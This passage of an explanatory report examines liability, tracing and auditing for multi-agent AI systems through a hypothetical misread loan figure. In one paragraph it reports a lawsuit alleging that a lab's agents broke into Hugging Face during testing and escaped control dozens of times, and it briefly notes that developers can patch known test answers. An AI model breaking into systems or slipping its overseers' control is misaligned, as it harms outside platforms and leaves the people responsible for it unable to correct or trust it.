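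Different authorities will supervise the bank's system and the model that misread the 8, so an authority investigating the refusal would not supervise that model. The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, which also has exclusive authority over many systems built on a model from the same corporate group. The bank's system uses other companies' models, so national authorities will supervise it.

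### What the applicant can claim in the EU

The bakery's owner can't claim compensation under the AI Act, which provides for fines, but she can under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. She can ask the bank for a copy of her personal data, which should include the €34,000, and the bank normally has a month to reply. She can then have the figure corrected. If the bank failed to take reasonable steps to keep her data accurate, it must compensate her for the resulting loss unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. Model providers usually process such data on the bank's instructions, in which case they owe her compensation only if they ignored those instructions or broke the GDPR's duties for such suppliers.

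This is probably her best claim, and it is against the bank. She may also be able to challenge the use of automation. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If the bank's loan officers almost always follow the draft, she could argue that producing its recommendation is also an automated decision and ask for a person to consider her application properly.

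The revised Product Liability Directive doesn't cover her loss, because it excludes purely financial losses such as a higher interest rate. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data that people don't use only for their work. For those losses it offers a much stronger basis for a claim, since an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The directive applies, through national laws, to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems that customers use over the internet.

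It would apply if a similar system read a prescription from a scan, dropped a decimal point and caused a patient to receive ten times the right dose. The patient's claim could go like this:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, and the court orders the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as the trace and its test results. The court has to limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.
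2. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
3. If the case is so technically complex that proof remains excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the vendor can try to prove otherwise.

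If the extraction model was a defective component, its provider may also be liable. The patient could then collect the full amount from either company, and neither could use a contract to limit its liability to her. The cap in the contract between them would matter only when they divided the cost.

A separate directive on AI liability, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to claim for financial losses. Without it, an applicant has to claim for them under the GDPR, anti-discrimination law, or ordinary national law, which usually requires her to prove fault.

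### Cases and laws in Canada and the United States

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early ruling on a company's responsibility for what its software tells customers. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this. The airline refused him the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. A British Columbia tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

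The ruling supports the view that a business answers to its customers for its AI. But it comes from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it, and the tribunal didn't consider whether a software supplier should reimburse the airline. The bakery's owner would also have a different case because she didn't rely on anything the bank's models wrote, whereas Moffatt bought tickets because of what the chatbot told him. Common-law courts are often reluctant to award damages for careless conduct that causes only financial loss.

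California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm or whether it was foreseeable, and can argue that someone else was partly at fault. If the bakery were in California, the bank couldn't blame the extraction model as an independent actor, but it could still blame the model's provider. The provider could respond that the bank should have checked the figure.

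In November 2026, California sued OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI had announced the break-in itself. The state alleges in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was entirely foreseeable. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

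No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The state is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance law, and wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation.

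The bank won't learn much about its own contracts from the case, because OpenAI was running its own agents and no customer had delegated work to them. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026, also undecided, is more relevant. Its claims about ChatGPT include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026). If a court accepts that a model can be a defective product, people harmed by one may be able to sue the provider directly, though perhaps still not for a purely financial loss.

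### Should the operator or the provider bear the loss?

Those who would hold the operator responsible can point out that the bank's choices turned a misreading into a refusal. It delegated the extraction, knew what the figure was for, and didn't give the scan to the reviewing model or the loan officer. Showing her the figure beside the scan would have taken perhaps a minute. The provider can't tell whether a number will be used to decide a loan or fill in a practice spreadsheet. If one file in 1,000 led to a wrong refusal that cost the applicant €4,000, making the provider fully liable would add an average of €4 to the cost of processing each file, compared with about 24 cents for drafting it now. A provider that charged everyone the same price would pass part of this on to customers with harmless uses.

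Inside the bank, the loan officer may get the blame because she signed the letter. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system she had little control over. Holding the bank responsible as an organisation avoids this and gives the bank a reason to improve her screen.

The case for holding providers responsible is that operators can't find or repair some faults. In 2025, serving faults made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks, and only Anthropic could fix those faults. One repair by a provider protects every customer, while 1,000 operators would each have to build their own checks. A provider that owes a customer at most $1,200 has little financial reason to look for rare errors in that customer's work, although it risks losing the customer.

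A wrong answer doesn't prove that the provider did anything wrong. A model that misreads one figure in 1,000 may be the best one available, and more careful work by its provider might not have prevented a given error. A provider is easier to fault when it knew of a weakness and didn't disclose it, or when it changed the model behind a name that was supposed to refer to a fixed version.

Under shared responsibility, the applicant can claim her whole loss from the bank, which then recovers part of it from the vendor or a provider. She doesn't have to work out which model made the mistake, and the companies with the records and contracts settle that among themselves. The weakness is that the caps leave the bank with little to recover.

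In the bakery case, the bank should probably bear most of the loss, since it skipped an easy check on a figure it knew was decisive. If an undisclosed change in the model caused the misreading, the provider should bear a larger share. The parties could write this into the contract by raising the liability cap for undisclosed changes and known but unreported faults. Few banks buy enough from a provider to insist on such a clause, so regulators or large groups of customers might have to push for it.

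### Proving which worker caused the loss

The trace shows that the scan contained €84,000 and the extraction model returned €34,000. This identifies which worker made the error, but not why. The scan may have been blurred, the vendor may have reduced its resolution to save money, or the provider may have changed its serving software that morning. The model that misread the owner's accounts may also no longer exist by the time she complains.

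A loss can also require more than one mistake. If the reviewing model had received the scan but also missed the error, correct work by either model would have got the owner her loan. Courts in many countries can then hold both responsible parties liable, but must still divide the cost between them.

A fault that only raises the error rate is even harder to prove in an individual case. Suppose the bank normally refuses 20 out of every 1,000 applicants by mistake, and a provider's serving fault raises this to 30. Ten people were refused loans because of the fault, but nobody can tell which ten. For each of the 30, the chance that the fault was responsible is one in three. A common-law court usually requires a claimant to show that her account is more likely true than not, so all 30 could lose against the provider. The statistics alone would favour each claimant only if the fault added more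 than 20 wrong refusals to the usual 20.

A contract can avoid this problem by requiring the provider to pay a fixed amount for every request it handled during a confirmed fault, regardless of what each answer led to. At €5 per request, the bank would receive €5,000 for 1,000 affected files, which it could use to recheck them all against the scans.

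## How can an orchestrator be audited when its workers are closed?

The bank has to know which requests the faulty model handled before it can recheck those 1,000 files or claim payment for them. It gets that information from the trace, which also provides much of the evidence for an audit of the whole system. An auditor can ask three different questions.

| Question | Evidence | Can the bank get it without a provider's help? |
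| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the system perform well? | Results on files with known answers | Yes, although it takes years to learn whether borrowers repay |
| Did the orchestrator follow its rules? | A complete trace and the rules in force that day | Yes, if the bank runs the orchestrator |
| Which component caused a given failure? | The trace, plus repeated runs with one thing changed | Often which component, seldom why it failed |

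A system can perform badly even when its orchestrator follows every rule it has. On the refused bakery owner's file, the orchestrator checked that each field contained a number, attached the lending policy and waited for the loan officer, as its rules required. But nobody compared the €34,000 profit with the scan, which showed €84,000. Conversely, a letter sent without approval breaks a rule even if the decision in it was right, and a test of accuracy alone would miss that.

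### What a trace should contain

The entry for the extraction step on the owner's file should look something like this.

| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File and step | Application 2291, step 1 of 4 | Bank |
| Software and policy | Orchestrator version 4.7, lending policy of 1 March | Bank |
| Time | Sent 10:42:07, answered 10:42:19 | Bank |
| Requested model and endpoint | Pinned version of the extraction model, European endpoint | Bank |
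| Returned model name | The same name | Provider |
| Provider's request number | A code that the provider can look up | Provider |
| Full input | Reference to the stored scan and instructions, with a hash of each | Bank |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 1,000 tokens of output | Bank |
| Full output | Profit 34000, and 11 other figures | Provider |
| Reason the answer stopped | Finished normally | Provider |
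| Tool actions | None | Bank |
| Refusals, retries and fallbacks | None | Bank and provider |
| Permissions | Read this application's folder until 11:42 | Bank |
| Checks | All fields filled: passed. Comparison with scan: not run | Bank |
| Approval | Not required at this step | Bank |
| Next use | Figures sent to the drafting and reviewing models | Bank |

The line about checks is probably the most useful, because it records a check that the orchestrator did not run. A trace that lists only the checks that passed can make a file look better reviewed than it was. The entry for the refusal letter needs the loan officer's name, the exact text she approved and everything her screen displayed, which didn't include the scan. If a model chooses the workers, the trace should also contain its plan and any scores it gave to workers it didn't choose.

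The bank can't confirm the returned model name from the trace alone, so it also needs the identity tests.

Recording only what each worker wrote saves space, but it can hide the cause of a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 failures from Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs whose logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. In at least 21% of cases, a developer could not reliably work out the cause from those logs. If the bakery's file held only outputs, a recommendation to refuse would look like the drafting model's mistake, because the auditor could not see that the model had received a profit figure of €34,000.

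OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring records, provides common names for many of these fields. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define separate names for the requested and the returned model, and also cover settings, token counts, the reason an answer stopped, and tool calls with their arguments and results. The fields for model and tool calls don't include permissions, human approvals or the operator's own checks, so the bank must add them. OpenTelemetry also warns that the recorded provider name may differ from the actual provider, because many hosting platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format.

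The conventions are not final. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software company TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. They still had "Development" status there, and the repository had no official release as of 21 August.

### Full records and private data

A trace complete enough to explain a refusal contains the owner's bank statements. By default, software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs, because they are sensitive and often large. A bank that kept this setting would have a record of every call but not of the €34,000 figure the model returned. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace.

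The bank's engineers could then see timings and model names, while only auditors and the complaints team could open the scans. The hash beside each reference lets an auditor confirm that nobody has changed the stored text. But a plain hash doesn't hide a short value. Someone who knows that a hash stands for a profit below €1 million can hash every possible whole-euro amount within seconds and find the match. The software should therefore mix a secret key into the value before hashing it.

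Deleting the stored text protects the applicant but prevents the bank from running the file again. The bank could keep the text for as long as the applicant can bring a claim, then delete it and keep the rest of the trace. The providers may hold their own copies for a different period, so the bank also has to check their retention rules.

### Finding the cause by running the file again

The trace shows that the drafting model received €34,000 and recommended refusal. It doesn't show what the model would have recommended with €84,000. To find out, the bank can run the file again with one thing changed and everything else as recorded. Models' answers vary, so it has to repeat each version many times. Suppose the bank discovers that the orchestration vendor's software shrinks scans before extraction, and gets these results:

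| Change | Steps run again | Refusals in 50 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Drafting and reviewing | 50 |
| Profit corrected to €84,000 | Drafting and reviewing | 1 |
| None | Extraction, drafting and reviewing | 11 |
| Scan kept at its original resolution | Extraction, drafting and reviewing | 2 |

The first row is a control and confirms that the replay reproduces the refusal. Refusing would have been correct under the lending policy if the profit had been €34,000. Correcting the figure removes nearly all the refusals, so the misreading caused the original refusal.

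The extraction model doesn't misread the scan every time. Running extraction again 50 times leads to 11 refusals, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%. Using the full-resolution scan leads to only two, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 1.5% of the time. The vendor therefore probably made the misreading more likely by shrinking the scans. At 24 cents a call and at most three calls per run, all 200 runs cost no more than $144. Unless the bank gives the models the recorded credit report each time, it will order 200 new ones.

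*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) turns this approach into a general method with five kinds of change. The investigator can rerun a step, force a specific action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on.

Rerunning an early step also reruns the later ones, which can make a harmless step look like the cause. If another model had sorted the bakery's documents before extraction, repeating the sorting would also have repeated the extraction and prevented most of the refusals. Shah therefore picks the last step where rerunning the file from there still clearly changes the outcome. In the bank's table, that step is extraction, because repeating only the later steps changes nothing.

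Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose the reviewing model had received the scan and also missed the error. The extraction model misreads this scan in 20% of runs, and the reviewing model misses such a misreading in 30%. The chance of a wrong refusal then depends on which of the two recorded mistakes the bank keeps in the replay:

| Mistakes kept from the original run | Wrong refusals |
| --- | --- |
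| Neither | 6% |
| The misreading | 30% |
| The missed review | 20% |
| Both | 100% |

Adding the misreading first raises the rate by 24 points, from 6% to 30%. Adding it second raises the rate by 80 points, from 20% to 100%. The average is 52 points. The same calculation for the missed review gives 14 and 70, an average of 42. The two averages add up to the whole rise of 94 points. Each average is called a Shapley value and measures how much that mistake contributed. Shah estimates it for longer runs by trying many random orders. Who should pay also depends on what each party had promised to check.

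Shah tested the method on two artificial cases with planted causes. In one, it found the decisive step. In the other, two steps caused the failure, and the method correctly attributed nearly equal shares of it to them (0.44 and 0.45). How well the method works on real failures is still unknown.

### How faithful is a replay?

A replay is only useful if it behaves like the original run, and investigators can easily be wrong about whether it does. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) demonstrates this with a test that involved no language model. The researchers saved 24 states of an environment in which tools failed at random, then restored five identical copies of each. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when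 20% failed.

The saved states lacked one detail, the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every replay matched. An investigator who had compared the copies only with one another would have noticed nothing wrong. (The final score was the same every time, so the error might not have mattered for a question about the outcome.)

With a closed model, the bank can't save the provider's internal state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, and none of the four repeated calls gave the same answer, while all 34 did on a system they ran themselves. Four calls is a small sample, and their settings allowed a lot of randomness. Still, the bank should expect to learn from replays how often a model makes a mistake, but not to recreate the exact answer the model gave at 10:42.

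The change must also be as narrow as possible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was moved, word for word, from their own reasoning to a user's or tool's message. The bank should therefore put the €84,000 in the same field, under the same label, as the original figure.

A bigger problem is that if the owner complains a year later, the provider may have updated or retired the extraction model. The regression test results from the week of the refusal are then the best substitute for rerunning the original model. If the model misread two of 200 test files one week and 14 the next, the bank has good evidence of a change around that time, although it won't know what the provider did.

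### Can a model find the fault by reading the trace?

Replays take work, so researchers have tried asking language models to read the log of a failed run and identify the agent and step responsible. Who&When, published in 2025, was the first benchmark for this task. Its best original method identified the right agent in about 54% of cases but, as Shah notes, the right step in only about 14%.

Chen and colleagues built a newer benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures of three agent systems. It includes the inputs and lets the investigating model rerun parts of the system.

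| What the investigating model had | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and the ability to run steps again | 67% | 33% |

These results support recording inputs, but even with a full trace and the correct answer to the original task, the investigating model named the wrong step about two times in three. Without that answer, which is closer to the bank's position when a complaint arrives, the best result fell to 61% for naming the agent and 28% for naming the step. Rerunning steps helped only a little, perhaps because, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the method followed each change for only three more steps.

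The models in these tests included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so current ones may well do better. *AgenTracer* reports that a small model trained specifically to trace faults beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18% on Who&When. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which models how an error spreads from step to step, reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares on that benchmark. All of those methods were still much worse at identifying the faulty step than at identifying the agent responsible.

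Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about which agent and step are responsible for a failure. Chen and colleagues' experts initially had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Benchmarks also define the responsible step differently. Who&When defines it as the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome. TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues' benchmark, assigns responsibility to a later checker if it was supposed to catch the mistake and failed to. If the reviewing model had received the scan and instructions to check it, the responsible step would therefore be extraction under Who&When's definition and the review under TraceElephant's.

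*Who&When Pro* avoids disputes over where a failure began by creating the failures itself. It replayed successful runs exactly up to some point, inserted one error, and collected 12,326 failures with a known origin. But inserted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 on a benchmark that mixes the two. The classifier did better on inserted errors and worse on natural failures. On another benchmark, a method that simply blamed every agent tied with GPT-4.1 on one common score.

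Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a finished log can't separate a cause from something that happened alongside the failure. Their criticism also applies to Cemri and colleagues' counts of failure types, which are useful as descriptions but weak evidence of causes. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) proposes running the system forward from each point in a failed run and measuring how well the runs from that point turn out. In the bank's table, 39 of 50 runs ended in approval when they started before extraction, and none did when they started after it. The drop locates the failure without anyone judging the log. Having a model read the trace still takes little compute and can help decide which steps to replay first.

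### Testing the orchestrator on its own

The bank can also test its orchestrator before anything goes wrong. It controls the connection between the orchestrator and the workers, so it can temporarily replace a worker with a small program that returns prepared answers, without any help from the providers.

| Test | Prepared situation | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted error | The liabilities are missing a zero | The arithmetic check stops the file |
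| Withheld worker | The reviewing endpoint returns a success code and an empty answer | The orchestrator uses the approved fallback or queues the file, and never skips the review |
| Conflicting answers | Two extraction models return €34,000 and €84,000 | The loan officer gets both figures and the scan |
| Task to escalate | The policy doesn't cover a loan from the owner's family | The orchestrator stops and asks a person |
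| Ordinary file | Nothing is wrong | The file goes through without a warning |

The ordinary files matter because an orchestrator that escalates everything would pass most of the other tests. When two workers disagree, the bank should also swap their names and repeat the test, because Mao and colleagues found that names influence which worker an orchestrator relies on.

If the orchestrator is a fixed program, a few runs through each branch of the code may be enough, but an orchestrator that is a model needs many more. If it handles a planted error correctly 30 times out of 30, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%. It takes about 300 correct runs to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. Prepared answers make that many runs affordable, because the bank pays only for the orchestrator's calls.

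The bank can check some rules without sampling, because a short program can search every trace for letters sent without a matching approval or for workers that opened a folder they had no permission to read. Tests with prepared answers are weak evidence of how well the real workers perform, so the bank still has to run the 200 old loan files through the complete system.

### A closed orchestrator made of closed workers

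Most of this is impossible with a bought orchestrator that hides its routing. Sakana AI presents Fugu's single endpoint as an advantage because customers don't have to design or operate the workflow, but it also leaves them with only one entry in the trace. According to *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task*, the workers include open models that Sakana AI doesn't name, and Fugu can call copies of itself. One request could therefore produce several layers of work that the customer never sees.

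The customer can still measure how well Fugu performs on old files and check Fugu's answers against the customer's own rules. But the customer can't check whether a second worker reviewed the first one's work or plant a wrong answer between two workers, and can replace only Fugu as a whole. If quality falls, the cause could be a new worker, a retuned safeguard classifier at a provider, or a change in Fugu itself.

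Customers can test plain Fugu indirectly by excluding models from its pool. If accuracy on 200 files fell from 90% to 80% without Claude, the system probably relied on Claude for this kind of work. The test wouldn't reveal which model handled any particular file.

Sakana AI has commercial reasons to keep its routing secret, but a sealed record could preserve that secrecy and still support an investigation. For each request, the vendor would store the full routing and send the customer a keyed hash of it with the answer. After a serious failure, an independent auditor would open the record and check it against the hash, which would reveal any later changes. A customer would probably have to negotiate for this. OpenRouter's Fusion requires less trust on this point because its activity page lists the models that ran.

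### What testing from outside cannot show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The last column applies them to the misread 8.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it might add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's requests | How often the model misreads similar scans |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Whether the model was nearly undecided between a 3 and an 8 |
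| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to train the model further | Which features of the scan led it to choose a 3 |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, deployment details and internal test results | Whether the provider changed its serving software that morning |

Black-box tests can prove that a fault exists by finding an example, but without further assumptions, no finite number of requests can prove that a fault is absent, because there are far too many possible inputs. An outside tester also can't study a provider's filters separately from the model. If a developer knows the test questions, it can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

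*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of black-box access and calls it the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model, and carries fewer risks for the developer than stronger access. The paper also describes the results as certain to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if auditors get the same service as customers, and even Fable 5's customers didn't all get the same service. The two papers are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary for an informative audit without being enough for one.

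For an operator, outside-the-box information is probably more useful than the weights. Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 and its hidden safeguard in 2026 both arose from how the company ran its models, and an auditor with only the original weights could have missed both. Even an auditor with unlimited access to every worker wouldn't learn from them that the bank never sent the scan to its reviewing model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an abstraction error when an auditor treats the evaluation of one part as if it covered the whole.

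### Which remedies exist today

| Remedy | What it could establish | Situation in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider disclosures | Which software and safeguards handled a request | Release notes, system cards and status pages, with little about individual requests |
| Inside access for auditors | Whether the provider's own account is accurate | Mostly voluntary and limited |
| Signed records | That nobody altered a record after signing it | Operators can sign their own traces; signed answers are not a standard feature of closed models |
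| Incident reporting | Whether a fault also affected other customers | Public notices and some legal duties to inform authorities |

Better disclosure would be the easiest improvement. A provider could put a code in each reply that identifies the exact serving configuration. After a fault, it would publish the affected codes, and the bank could search its traces for them. Some endpoints already return such a code, called a system fingerprint, but none of the hosted replies in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test included one. Providers may hesitate because the codes would also reveal how often they change their systems.

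Inside access could show whether such disclosures are true. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the first of which they describe as the best of current practice. The second gives auditors more confidential information and makes them less dependent on the company's statements. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they place even the best current practice at the lowest level. They also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that it lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. An audit of Fable 5 on its launch day would have been out of date within days because of changes to the model's safeguards.

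Banks in the EU have some leverage over AI providers. For services that support critical functions, DORA requires contracts to give the bank, or an auditor it appoints, rights of access, inspection and audit. A small bank may still struggle to get meaningful access from a large AI company, but several banks could share the cost of one auditor.

The bank can make its own trace more trustworthy without waiting for anyone. Its software can include in each entry a hash of the previous one, and send the last hash of the day to an outside party. If someone then changes the entry from 10:42, every hash after it stops matching. This also protects the applicant, because a bank facing a claim has a motive to edit its records. But the hashes can't show whether an entry was correct when it was written, for example whether it named the right model.

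Incident reports reach authorities more reliably than they reach customers. DORA requires banks to report major technology incidents, and the AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to report serious ones. A fault that makes a model misread one digit in a few hundred scans would probably fall below both thresholds. Anthropic published a detailed account of its 2025 faults voluntarily, weeks after they began. The bank could ask for a contract term that requires the provider to notify it within, say, five days of confirming a fault and to identify the model, the times and the affected request numbers. The bank could then use those numbers to find every affected loan file in its traces in a few minutes.
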